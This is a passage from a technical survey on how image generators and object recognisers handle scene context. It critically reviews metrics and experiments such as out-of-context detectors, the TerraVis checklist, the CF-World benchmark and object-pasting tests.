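The last term is the PMI under the first distribution minus the PMI under the second, averaged over the first. We can roughly estimate it as the average pair divergence minus twice the average single divergence. In the paper's units, this estimate is 6.3 for ProjectedGAN and 2.6 to 5.0 for the other seven generators, which supports the conclusion about bearded babies. Kim and colleagues also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a much higher pair divergence than version 1.5 (106.9 against 60.7), but the estimates are 10.4 for version 2.1 and 12.0 for version 1.5. Almost the whole gap in pair divergence therefore comes from single attributes, and the newer version doesn't seem to have been worse at combining them.

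Divergences also average over all pictures, which makes them insensitive to rare combinations. In the table of indoor grass, the pair divergence between generated and real pictures is only about 0.06 bits, even though indoor grass is 20 times as common in the generated ones. The log-ratio for that one combination is more useful for finding such an error.

The way attributes are scored can create or hide relations between them. Kim and colleagues measure each attribute relative to the average of all attributes on the list. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) prove in *RA-ClipScore* that if the list has only two entries, an image's scores for them are exact opposites, so no picture could score high on both "grass" and "living room" if those were the only two. Lu and colleagues avoid this by testing each attribute separately, comparing the image with "This is a photo of grass" and "This is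 a photo without grass".

They also repeated the experiment with glasses. With their method, the divergence for eyeglasses alone rose from 4.52 to 693.97 when the wearers changed from men to women, which they present as evidence of sensitivity. If their sets contained equal numbers of wearers, however, this increase would be a problem, because it would mean that the score for eyeglasses depends on who is wearing them, and so mixes the object with its context.

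### Co-occurrence in the four diffusion models

In an appendix, Bohacek and colleagues examined which concepts are active together. They put the activations in a table Z, with a row for each picture and a column for each concept, and calculated ZᵀZ. The entry for grass and sofas, for example, is the grass activation times the sofa activation, summed over all pictures.

The generated and real pictures had about the same number of active pairs. The eigenvalues of the matrices, which measure how much of the co-activation each independent pattern accounts for, also declined similarly. But many pairs active in generated pictures were not active in real ones. The 100 strongest patterns matched only partly, and the weaker patterns matched less well.

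This is suggestive, and Bohacek and colleagues think such differences may contribute to failures in scenes with several objects. But ZᵀZ contains raw co-activation, with no adjustment for chance, so a model that draws too many palm trees will have larger entries for palm trees with almost everything else. Two samples of real photographs would also contain different rare pairs, so interpreting the number of new pairs requires a comparison between real samples, like the one Bau and colleagues made for bedrooms.

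A rare error also barely changes the strongest patterns. If grass and interiors were the only two concepts in the table above, each with an activation of 1 where present, the strongest pattern in the real pictures and the strongest in the generated ones would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. They would look nearly identical despite a 20-fold increase in indoor grass.

Testing every pair separately is difficult because 32,000 concepts form about 512 million pairs. Even a test with one false alarm per 10,000 pairs would wrongly flag about 51,000. Rare pairs are also hard to measure. The ten real pictures of indoor grass in the example are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000, so the log-ratio could be between 3.4 and 5.4. A pair that occurs in one of every 10,000 pictures on average would be absent from more than a third of samples of 10,000 pictures.

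Measuring single concepts takes far fewer pictures than measuring pairs. Bohacek and colleagues derive a limit on a score's sampling error, but the last step of their proof drops a factor of two. After correction, a score based on 10,000 pictures still has at least a 96% probability of being within 0.05 of its true value, provided that activations lie between 0 and 10. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the same sample may not show how often concepts occur together. For pairs, it is more practical to choose a few hundred doubtful ones in advance, or to search one set of pictures and confirm the findings in another.

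### Position in the frame

The same reasoning applies to where an object appears. For an object at place j in one type of scene, the comparison is

position shift = log₂ [ p(object at j | scene) in generated / in real ] − log₂ [ p(object | scene) in generated / in real ]

The second term removes any change in how common the object is in that scene. Suppose 60% of house pictures in both sets contain a door, but the door is in the top third of the frame in 0.3% of real pictures and 3% of generated ones. The second term is then zero, so the shift is log₂(10), or about 3.3.

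Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison using CLIP's scores for individual image patches. For each ImageNet class and each patch, they subtracted the average score in generated pictures from the average in real ones. The mean size of the difference was 0.0136 for StyleGAN-XL, 0.0146 for a latent diffusion model and 0.0232 for BigGAN. The diffusion model tended to place burritos too high in the frame, and BigGAN generated electric guitars at the same angle of about 45 degrees, while poses varied more in real photographs.

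Generated images can differ from real photographs without being wrong. In StyleGAN-XL's images, rotary telephones appear in more varied positions than in real photographs, where they are mostly centred, but a telephone off to one side doesn't break any scene relation. Averaging over all settings would also miss a lawn in a living room, because it lies where outdoor grass usually does, so researchers would have to compare only living rooms.

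An object's position in an image also depends on how the photograph is framed. A door in a roof and a door in a wall can occupy the same patch if one photograph is a close-up and the other shows the whole house. To test whether a door is in the right part of a house, a researcher would have to measure its position relative to the house and the ground, for example with an object detector's bounding boxes.

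## Finding misplaced objects in finished images

Comparing thousands of generated pictures with photographs can show that a generator draws grass indoors too often, but it doesn't identify the faulty pictures. Discarding them requires a detector that can find the misplaced object in a single finished image. To build one, researchers have either trained a model to predict each object from the rest of the scene and flagged objects that don't match the prediction, or given a vision-language model a checklist of possible faults.

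### Predicting objects from their surroundings

A misplaced object can look perfectly normal in itself, so context detectors compare two scores. The object score measures how much a region looks like a certain object, and the context score measures how strongly the surroundings suggest that object. Sun and Jacobs (2017), in *Seeing What Is Not There*, set out what the combinations mean:

| Object score | Context score | Interpretation |
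|---|---|---|
| High | High | Typical object |
| High | Low | Out-of-context object |
| Low | High | Missing object |

If both scores are low, the object is neither present nor expected. A context model can learn from ordinary pictures alone, which is a great advantage because pictures of misplaced objects are rare.

Work on finding misplaced objects in images goes back at least to Choi, Torralba and Willsky's *Context models and out-of-context objects* (2012). Acharya, Roy and colleagues write in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) that the earlier paper used a graph of the objects in a picture to find violations of common rules, such as flying cars or objects of unusual size. They say early detectors relied on relations that researchers specified by hand. Later detectors learned the relations from data.

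*COSMO* (Bozcan and Kalkan, 2018) uses a Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units that assigns a probability to every combination of their values. It was built for robots and works with labelled scenes rather than pixels. Its visible units represent 90 kinds of object, the spatial relations between them (such as "left" or "on top") and the actions they permit, such as sitting. Its 400 hidden units learn which of these tend to occur together. Each state of the network has an energy E and a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ, so familiar combinations have low energy.

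To check a scene, COSMO sets the visible units to what is there, lets the hidden units settle, and then draws a new value for each object that is present:

p(object stays on) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the weighted sum of everything connected to the object. Suppose the other contents of a living room give grass an x of −3. The probability is then about 0.05, so COSMO will usually switch the grass off, which marks it as out of context.

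Bozcan and Kalkan tested this by adding randomly chosen objects to real scenes. Precision, the share of flagged objects that were really extra, was 0.918. Recall, the share of extra objects that COSMO flagged, was only 0.048. At these rates, COSMO would find 48 of 1,000 added objects and raise about four false alarms. The low recall may be partly due to the test, because a randomly chosen object can fit the scene, and no detector should flag a lamp added to a living room. It is also unclear what the two figures measure, because the paper reuses its formulas from a task about missing objects, and those formulas count the objects that the model switches on, not off.

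### The graph-based detector of 2022

Acharya and colleagues started from pixels. Their detector treats each object in a picture as a node in a graph and passes information between nodes through two networks. One network shares the objects' visual features. The other shares their labels, positions and sizes, so it can learn, for example, that sofas and televisions go together. Together they predict a label for each object with the help of its neighbours. A separate classifier predicts the label from the object's own bounding box, without the neighbours. The detector then measures how much the two predictions disagree, using the KL divergence:

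score = Σ p(label) · log₂ [ p(label) / q(label) ]

The paper doesn't specify which prediction is p and which is q, so here p is the prediction from the box alone and q is the prediction that uses context. Suppose p gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. In a meadow, the neighbours might change these to 0.8 and 0.2, for a score of about 0.05. In a living room, they might change them to 0.1 and 0.9, for a score of about 2.5. A threshold between these scores would flag only the cow in the living room.

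The training photographs showed objects in their normal surroundings. For testing, Acharya and colleagues made 106,036 altered photographs. In about two thirds, they pasted an object into the wrong kind of scene, such as an elephant indoors or a refrigerator outdoors. In the rest, they enlarged an object by a factor of two to five. They also tested the detector on the simulated household scenes of Bomatter and colleagues. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a misplaced object higher than a normal one (0.5 for guessing).

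| Information given to the detector | Altered photographs | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| True boxes and labels | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| True boxes only | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Neither | 0.771 | not reported |

In practice nobody supplies the boxes and labels, so 0.771 is the most relevant figure. Objects of the wrong size were harder to detect than objects in the wrong scene (0.921 against 0.986 with true boxes and labels), because a photograph doesn't record how far away an object is.

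Even the high scores may be weak evidence that the detector uses context. As a baseline, Acharya and colleagues treated the classifier's low confidence in its own label as a sign that an object was misplaced, and the AUC was 0.043. A value so far below 0.5 means that the ranking was almost perfectly backwards, so reversing it would give 0.957, nearly as good as the full detector, without any context model. The altered objects must therefore differ from the others in some simple way, perhaps by being larger or less hidden than most objects in a photograph. In the simulated scenes, the reversed baseline would score 0.598, slightly better than the graph-based detector with true boxes only.

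In the experiment, adding the context network raised the accuracy of labels for normal objects from 77% to 98% and lowered it for misplaced ones from 69% to 30%. Detecting misplaced objects relies on this contrast, so the object detector that supplies the labels should use as little context as possible. If it labels a cow on a sofa as a dog because of the sofa, the two predictions agree and the cow goes undetected.

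These context detectors were all developed for photographs or labelled scenes, and generated pictures pose different problems. A generator blends a lawn into a room without the hard edges of a pasted object, so a detector loses one accidental clue. The 80 object classes in the altered photographs also don't include grass or doors. A detector for indoor lawns would have to learn about surfaces and parts of buildings as well as movable objects.

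### Finding where an object is absent

Sun and Jacobs used the context score for the reverse task, finding places where an object should be but isn't. Their example was the curb ramp, a small slope between the pavement and the street that wheelchair users need at crossings. The surroundings indicate where a ramp belongs even if nobody has built one.

To train a context model, they covered existing ramps with black rectangles and taught a network to distinguish these places from covered places without a ramp. This has two drawbacks. The network can learn irrelevant details of the rectangle's edge, and it needs a rectangle at every position it checks. They therefore showed the network each picture with and without the rectangle and penalised any difference between its outputs Q:

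total loss = classification loss + 0.5 · ‖Q(covered picture) − Q(original picture)‖

Keeping the two outputs equal forces the network to ignore whatever is under the rectangle. After training, it can scan a whole picture without covering anything, which cut the time for one street panorama from about five minutes to less than four seconds. Small changes to the pixels in the middle of the input barely affected the output, so the network had learned to ignore the object.

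The final step removes every place where an ordinary detector has found a ramp and keeps the remaining places with a high context score. In 543 street panoramas, the 500 highest-scoring regions contained 27% of the missing ramps. In a smaller comparison with 255 regions of 100 × 100 pixels, the network found 21.6 missing ramps on average, compared with 3.2 for a map of where ramps usually appear in the frame. The network must therefore have learned something about the surroundings beyond a ramp's usual position. The ordinary detector caused 77% of the false reports by overlooking an existing ramp.

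With small changes, the same method finds out-of-context objects. Sun and Jacobs searched a collection of photographs for faces with a high object score and a low context score, and counted a face as out of context if no body visibly supported it. They found 27 among 500 candidates, compared with 14 by random selection. They call the result preliminary, and about 19 of every 20 candidates were ordinary faces. The missing-object task could be just as useful for generated pictures, since a house without a door may also reveal a gap in scene relations.

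### A checklist for a vision-language model

Context detectors only recognise objects and relations from their training data. A vision-language model can answer questions about almost anything in a picture. But simply asking it to rate how realistic a picture is doesn't work well. When Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *TerraVis*, asked GPT-5.5 for a rating from 1 to 5, it gave nearly every picture a high score. TerraVis instead has the model work through 18 separate checks:

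| Level | Checks |
|---|---|
| Object (7) | Impossible identity, distorted shape, body anatomy, structure of non-living things, surface texture, text and symbols, object-context |
| Interaction (8) | Objects passing through each other, support and stability, response to force, contact with water or similar media, shadows and reflections, source of light or heat, response to heat or cold, behaviour that doesn't fit the event |
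| Scene (3) | Relative size, depth order and occlusion, continuity between regions |

Several of these checks correspond to the five relations of Biederman and colleagues. Support and Size each have a check, while Interposition is split between passing through and occlusion. The object-context check covers Probability and is for anything clearly inappropriate for the scene, such as a dog working in an office. Position has no check of its own, so a door in a roof might count as an object-context violation, a misplaced part of a building, or neither.

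The procedure has four steps:

1. The model checks whether the picture shows recognisable objects or a scene. Charts, logos, posters and abstract patterns drop out, but cartoons stay in.
2. It answers one question for each of the 18 types of violation. For every "yes" it names the affected object and describes the visible evidence.
3. It classifies each violation as major if it affects the main subject or another central element, and as minor if it affects the background.
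4. A formula turns the counts into a score:

S = exp[−λ · (major violations + α · minor violations)]

Fu and colleagues set λ to 1 and α to 0.5. In a picture of a living room with grass for a floor and unreadable titles on a distant bookshelf, the model might classify the grass as a major violation and the titles as a minor one. The score would then be exp[−(1 + 0.5)], or about 0.22. With only the grass violation it would be about 0.37, and with only the titles, about 0.61. A picture with no detected violations scores 1.

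The model reports only the most obvious fault of each type, so a living room with a lawn and a cow would be penalized no more for its object-context violation than one with just a lawn. But a single fault can trigger several checks. For example, a badly drawn chair might count as distorted, wrongly built and wrongly supported.

Almost all of the method's value comes from the checks rather than the formula that combines their results. A linear score with the same weights ranks the pictures in exactly the same order as the exponential formula, because both depend only on the weighted count. Ignoring the difference between major and minor violations lowers the rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.428 to 0.426.

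### Agreement with human ratings

Fu and colleagues used five generators to make one picture from each of 1,800 prompts, 200 from the COCO-T2I collection and 1,600 from GenAI-Bench. For half of the pictures, three people each rated how well the content fitted the real world. TerraVis's strongest rival was RAHF, a model trained on human feedback about generated pictures, including their visible artefacts. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

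| Generator | TerraVis, COCO-T2I | RAHF, COCO-T2I | TerraVis, GenAI-Bench | RAHF, GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5-Large | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| All pictures together | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

When the pictures come from different generators, TerraVis agrees with people more than the other metrics do. Within a single generator, RAHF does better than TerraVis in five of the ten comparisons, but in none involving the two proprietary generators, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. RAHF is about 50 times faster. Other common metrics do worse on the combined pictures. VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, scores 0.26 and 0.12, and HPSv3, which predicts human preferences,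 scores 0.28 and 0.10.

Splitting the task into separate questions greatly improved recall. When the same model received all the instructions at once, it flagged only 15% of the COCO-T2I pictures in which most raters saw a violation, and 20% of those from GenAI-Bench. Separate questions raised these figures to 52% and 48%, but lowered precision from 86% to 76% on COCO-T2I and from 93% to 89% on GenAI-Bench. TerraVis still misses about half of the faulty pictures. One of them shows several lanterns floating below some branches with nothing holding them up, which clearly violates Support.

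These figures count a picture as correct if TerraVis and the raters both found some fault in it, even if they found different ones. They therefore don't show how reliably TerraVis detects misplaced objects. The object-context check alone correlates at 0.216 with the human ratings, the third highest of the 18, so it carries useful information. Vision-language models also make characteristic errors on incongruent objects, which could affect this check more than most.

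The choice of model matters too. With Gemma 4 31B in place of GPT-5.5, agreement with people was about the same or better, and the ranking of the five generators differed by one swapped pair. But on COCO-T2I, the rankings from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL-32B had a Kendall correlation of only 0.20, meaning they ordered four of the ten pairs of generators differently.

### What the checklist found in five generators

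The next table shows how the generators ranked, and which types of violation made up an unusually large part of each one's total.

| Generator | Rank on COCO-T2I (TerraVis / people) | Rank on GenAI-Bench (TerraVis / people) | Prominent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 | Object-context, relative size |
| FLUX.2-dev | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | Text and symbols |
| Nano Banana Pro | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 | Object-context |
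| Qwen-Image | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | Distorted shapes |
| SD 3.5-Large | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | Distorted shapes, anatomy, textures |

FLUX.2-dev came first on GenAI-Bench even though the two proprietary generators usually do better on conventional metrics. Fu and colleagues looked through the pictures and found that it often draws simpler scenes, which leave less room for mistakes. A generator could therefore improve its score by leaving things out, without learning anything new about how the parts of a scene relate.

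Misplaced objects fall under the object-context category, which makes up a substantially larger share of the violations by GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro than of those by the other generators. Fu and colleagues call these shares "violation rates", but they explain in the same appendix that the figures don't measure how often a violation occurs.

Misplaced objects can make up a larger share of one generator's errors even if it misplaces objects less often than another. Suppose generators A and B each make 1,000 pictures. A makes 100 errors, of which 30 are misplaced objects, and B makes 300 errors, of which 45 are misplaced objects. The share is 30% for A and only 15% for B, yet B misplaces objects one and a half times as often. Newer generators have largely stopped drawing malformed bodies and textures, and each fault that disappears raises the share of those that remain. The finding suggests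 that scene relations are a larger part of what still goes wrong in GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, but it doesn't show that they misplace objects more often than the others.

Multiplying each share by the generator's average number of violations per picture would give the fraction of pictures with at least one object-context violation, because TerraVis counts each type of violation at most once per picture.

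Violations of support make up less than 4% of the total. Fu and colleagues warn that this may reflect the prompts more than the generators' ability, since few prompts describe scenes where support could easily go wrong.

### When the prompt asked for something odd

TerraVis doesn't take the prompt into account, so it can't distinguish a generator's mistake from a user's wish. A misplaced lawn is worth one major violation here:

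| Prompt | Picture | TerraVis score | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A living room" | Lawn on the floor | 0.37 | Misplaced object |
| "A living room" | Carpet on the floor | 1.00 | No error |
| "A living room with a lawn for a floor" | Lawn on the floor | 0.37 | No error |
| "A living room with a lawn for a floor" | Carpet on the floor | 1.00 | Ignored request |

Both mismatches occur in the data. Given a prompt for an ancient library with books floating "as if by magic", the generator produced that scene, and TerraVis scored the picture 0.01. Given a prompt for a field without a single blade of grass, the generator included grass anyway, and TerraVis gave the picture the maximum score of 1.00.

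Fu and colleagues deliberately count any dragon as a violation because they want to measure whether a picture fits the real world, separately from whether it follows the prompt. That is reasonable, but it makes the scores depend on the prompts. GenAI-Bench contains more requests for fictional creatures and implausible scenes than COCO-T2I, and the share of impossible identities was higher there for all five generators. A generator that follows such requests will score lower than one that ignores them. This might contribute to the high object-context shares of GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, though the published shares don't separate requested violations from unrequested ones.

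Agreement with human raters isn't conclusive, because the raters used the same standard and also gave the floating books the lowest rating. Some of the correlation may come from pictures like that one. The check for impossible identities has the highest correlation of all 18, and recognising a dragon is much easier than noticing a door of the wrong size.

A simple remedy would be an extra step that compares each violation with the prompt and removes only those the user asked for.

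### Can generators break the rules on request?

A generator that never puts grass indoors would do well on TerraVis, but it would be useless to someone who wants an image of grass indoors. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested whether generators can depart from reality, using a benchmark called CF-World. It has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and social life, each with three prompts. The factual prompt follows the rules of the real world. The explicit prompt changes a rule and describes the visible result, while the implicit prompt makes the same change but leaves the generator to infer the result. An explicit prompt might state that gravity points upwards and that a dropped cup therefore rests on the ceiling. The implicit version would not mention the ceiling.

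A vision-language model scores each picture using questions written for its prompt. The score depends mostly on whether the main subject follows the stated rule, less on whether the surroundings are consistent with it, and very little on basic picture quality. All 14 generators scored lower on explicit prompts than on factual ones, and lower still on implicit ones. This held with both scoring models. The table shows some of the scores given by Gemini-3-Pro.

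| Generator | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. If a generator scores below 0.5 on the factual picture, its explicit and implicit scores for that scenario are set to zero. This rule can't explain the whole drop for Nano Banana Pro. Its factual average of 0.93 means that at most about 14% of its factual pictures scored below 0.5, so without the rule its explicit score could have been at most about 0.90. For weaker generators, the rule could explain much more of the drop.

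Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to "prior lock-in", meaning that a generator has learned so firmly how things usually look that it can't depart from it. They also suggest that stronger knowledge of the real world can hinder such departures. Their main results give the second claim little support, because the four proprietary generators have the highest factual and explicit scores, and BAGEL improved on both when it reasoned in writing first.

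A follow-up experiment suggests another cause. Ten open generators drew simple symbolic scenes under real rules and altered ones, such as gravity pointing sideways. Scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 even under real rules, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 under both. So these generators often have trouble applying a stated rule, whether or not it matches the real world.

### Unusual combinations are easier than unusual rules

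A lawn in a living room breaks no law of nature, so Lei and colleagues' experiment on pairs of things that rarely occur together is more relevant. They took 113 such pairs and made a common counterpart for each. The same ten generators scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. Rarity therefore lowered scores, but much less than altering a rule did. Replacing the names of objects or attributes in explicit prompts with descriptions raised every generator's score by between 0.01 and 0.09. If a generator keeps drawing a carpet instead of a lawn, asking for "short green blades growing from soil" might work slightly better.

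Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, found an even sharper contrast in five older generators. People judged whether each picture followed its prompt, with 25 to 30 prompts for each type of difficulty. The generators succeeded on 54% to 76% of prompts that called for a mismatched foreground and background, but on only 0% to 7% of those that reversed a normal relation. The exact figures are uncertain with so few prompts, but these generators seem far better at placing an object in an unusual setting than at reversing how two things normally relate.

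A useful generator must therefore learn the scene relations and be able to suspend one on request. These requirements don't have to conflict, because the prompt can specify which relation to suspend. GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro do comparatively well on both TerraVis and CF-World. FLUX.2-dev matches them on TerraVis but does much worse on CF-World, so a good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

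Testing both abilities on the same pair of object and setting would show the difference. The table gives invented results for three generators that each draw living rooms with and without a request for a lawn.

| Generator | Lawn without a request | Lawn on request |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the relation and can suspend it | 0.1% | 95% |
| Has learned grass without context | 2% | 95% |
| Applies the relation rigidly | 0.1% | 30% |

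The experimenter needs both plain prompts and explicit requests, because plain prompts can't distinguish the first generator from the third and requests can't distinguish the first from the second. A low success rate on request could also mean that the generator draws grass badly or ignores details in prompts. To check for this, the experimenter should also request a lawn in a garden, much as CF-World checks the factual picture first. If the garden lawn appears reliably and the indoor one doesn't, the indoor setting is the likely cause of the failures.

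## Moving objects into wrong settings to test recognition

In a paired test of object recognition, the experimenter keeps the object the same, changes one of its relations to the scene, and measures how much the model's answer changes. The simplest version is the transplant test, in which the experimenter cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another.

### Reading a change in accuracy

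effect of a relation = accuracy with the relation intact − accuracy with the relation broken

The model doesn't use the relation between an object and its setting if moving the object into a wrong setting has no effect on accuracy, but if accuracy falls, the model does use the relation and perhaps relies on it too much.

How much a model should rely on the setting depends on how clearly the object is visible. A cow in a sharp close-up is identifiable in any setting, so a model that stops recognising it on a sofa has learned a context shortcut. If the cow is only a brown smudge, even a perfect recogniser would take the setting into account. Human accuracy on the same pictures provides a rough standard.

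Neither result means much unless the object stays as easy to see as before. Pasting alone can lower accuracy, as it did for people, so a fair test compares objects pasted into congruent scenes with objects pasted into incongruent ones. A change can also make an object easier to see while breaking a relation. The two effects may then cancel out, making it look as if the network doesn't use the relation.

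### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. They ran Faster R-CNN, then one of the strongest detectors, on each version. The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at one. The elephant also changed the results for objects it didn't touch. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

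To show that this wasn't an isolated case, Rosenfeld and colleagues picked random pairs of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. They pasted an object from one photograph into the other and moved it in steps of 10 pixels, which typically gave about a thousand pictures per pair. Five detectors made similar errors. In one picture, a keyboard partly covered a hot dog, and the strongest detector reported the hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. The researchers ranked the pictures by how many new kinds of object the detector reported, so these examples are among the worst cases.

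An elephant is improbable anywhere in a living room. Moving it simultaneously changes its position, what it rests on, the objects near it and the objects it covers. The detector's output varies as the elephant moves, which shows that it depends on more than the elephant's own pixels, but doesn't show which of these changes matters.

The detectors had probably never seen an elephant next to a bookshelf, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to other places within the same photograph. The detectors still made errors. When the copy of a cow was near a television, the detector labelled the cow's foot "remote". It also mistook the base of a partly hidden plant near a person's hand for a handbag or a cup. These errors therefore don't require combining different photographs, and both examples look like context shortcuts. But the control consists of four randomly picked photographs, with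 no error rate.

### How much occlusion and pasted edges explain

Rosenfeld and colleagues did measure how often a pasted object disturbed the detection of the original ones. For 29 pictures, they matched the detector's boxes before and after pasting and calculated

match score = total overlap of matched boxes / number of boxes

The number of boxes is the larger of the two counts, after subtracting one from the second for the pasted object. If a picture had four boxes and the detector still returns three of them exactly, the score is 0.75. A position counts as affected if its score is below a chosen threshold.

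| Positions included | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

Occlusion seems to explain most of the disturbance, since the share of affected positions falls from 20.6% to 4.5% when positions with occlusion are excluded. The paper doesn't specify whether the table's lower rows are percentages of all positions or only of those that remain. If they are of all positions, the table exaggerates the role of occlusion. The table also doesn't count how often the detector missed or mislabelled the pasted object itself, which is the most famous failure.

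Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the effects without occlusion occur because detectors mix features from an object with features from its surroundings. They examined a partly hidden cat that another detector, YOLOv3, had labelled "zebra". The label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside the detected box. It changed to "cat" when they also blanked the background inside the box, and then to "dog" when they added random noise outside the box. Noise isn't associated with any particular setting, so stray features can cause a wrong label even when the detector hasn't learned a relation between the object and the scene. However, this evidence comes from one picture.

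Pasting also leaves abrupt edges around the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention these as a possible cause but didn't test them, and copying an object within its own photograph leaves the same kind of edge. Bomatter and colleagues partly checked this in *When Pigs Fly*. They gave Faster R-CNN the correct box, so it only had to label the object. For objects about two degrees across, its accuracy was 44.3% in the original photographs, 27.3% after pasting into the right type of setting and 20.1% after pasting into the wrong type. So about 17 of the 24 points were lost even when the type of setting was right. Edges probably contributed to that loss, but the pasted objects may also have been the wrong size for their new surroundings.

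### One relation at a time in rendered rooms

Rendering an object into a 3D scene avoids the edges left by cutting and pasting, and lets the experimenter keep other objects from covering the target. Bomatter and colleagues built 15,773 test pictures this way, with 36 kinds of object in seven virtual apartments.

| Condition | Pictures | Change to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,309 | None |
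| No context | 2,309 | Plain grey or noise replaces everything around the object |
| Gravity | 2,934 | The object floats 25 cm above its usual place |
| Co-occurrence | 1,453 | The object stands somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom |
| Gravity and co-occurrence | 910 | The object hangs in front of a wall, window or doorway in an unlikely room |
| Size | 5,858 | The object is two, three or four times its normal size |

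The gravity condition breaks Support, and the co-occurrence condition covers both Probability and Position. Four people had indicated the rooms and places where each object was likely to be found.

Testing objects without context distinguishes two reasons a wrong setting can lower accuracy. If accuracy falls only to the level without context, the network has lost the help of the object's usual surroundings. If it falls further, the new surroundings are misleading the network.

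In about 67,000 trials, people recognised objects better in normal rooms than without context, especially when the objects were small. Small floating objects were slightly harder to recognise than the same kinds of object on a blank background. When objects both floated and appeared in a room where they don't usually belong, accuracy fell far below the level without context.

Bomatter and colleagues' model, CRTNet, was less accurate than people overall but showed a similar pattern. Normal context raised its accuracy by 4% over no context for both small and large objects. Each violation lowered accuracy, and for small objects, every violation made it less accurate than having no context. The main paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them, so the order of the conditions is clearer than the exact differences.

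The rule for reading such results implies that CRTNet uses support, co-occurrence and size, though the evidence for size is the least certain. Bomatter and colleagues grouped the results by how large each object appeared in the picture, comparing an enlarged mug, for example, with normal objects of similar apparent size. This removes the advantage of extra pixels, but the enlarged and normal objects in a group may then be of different kinds, some of which are harder to recognise at any size.

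The absolute accuracies of people and models aren't directly comparable either, because people could type any word while the models chose from a fixed list. The models also learned from ordinary photographs and covered only the 16 kinds of object that appeared in both the photographs and the virtual rooms.

### A model with separate streams for object and setting

CRTNet processes the object and its setting separately, then decides how much weight to give the setting. It works in four steps:

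1. One network processes a close-up of the object, and another processes the whole picture. Both inputs have 224 × 224 pixels, so the object appears in more detail in the close-up.
2. The model divides the features of the whole picture into a 7 × 7 grid. Six attention layers combine information from these 49 positions with the object's features, and the result gives one set of label probabilities.
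3. A separate classifier predicts the label from the close-up alone and estimates its own confidence, p, between 0 and 1.
4. The final answer is a weighted average:

final probabilities = p · (object alone) + (1 − p) · (object with context)

Suppose the prediction from the object alone gives "mug" a probability of 0.8, but the other prediction gives it only 0.2 because the setting is strange. If the object-only prediction has weight p = 0.9, the final probability is 0.74, and the mug is still recognisable. If p = 0.3, the final probability is 0.38. A strange setting therefore affects recognition less when the object is clear.

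Bomatter and colleagues report that CRTNet's accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the six conditions and two object sizes. The correlation was 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.66 for DenseNet, a classifier that received only the cropped object. A version of CRTNet that based its final answer on the object alone also reached 0.89, so the high correlation doesn't show that CRTNet uses context as people do. It must depend heavily on something else, possibly the fact that people and models both recognise large objects more easily than small ones.

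The photographs with pasted objects allow a more direct comparison. The table shows the share of correct answers lost when the object is in an incongruent setting instead of a congruent one.

| Object size (degrees of visual angle) | People | CRTNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.75–2.25 | 54% | 49% |
| 3.5–4.5 | 41% | 41% |
| 7–9 | 17% | 24% |

CRTNet doesn't rely on context much more than humans do. Both humans and CRTNet lose a smaller share of their accuracy as the object gets larger, as a sensible recogniser would. DenseNet, which sees little beyond the object, lost only 6% to 11% at the three larger sizes, so most of CRTNet's loss probably comes from the setting.

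### Giant objects that people miss

A model can also do better than people because it doesn't use the relation between an object and its scene. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) asked 60 people to search rendered scenes for named objects, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Each person had one second per scene, and half of the scenes contained the object. In some scenes, the object was in its usual place but three to four times its normal size.

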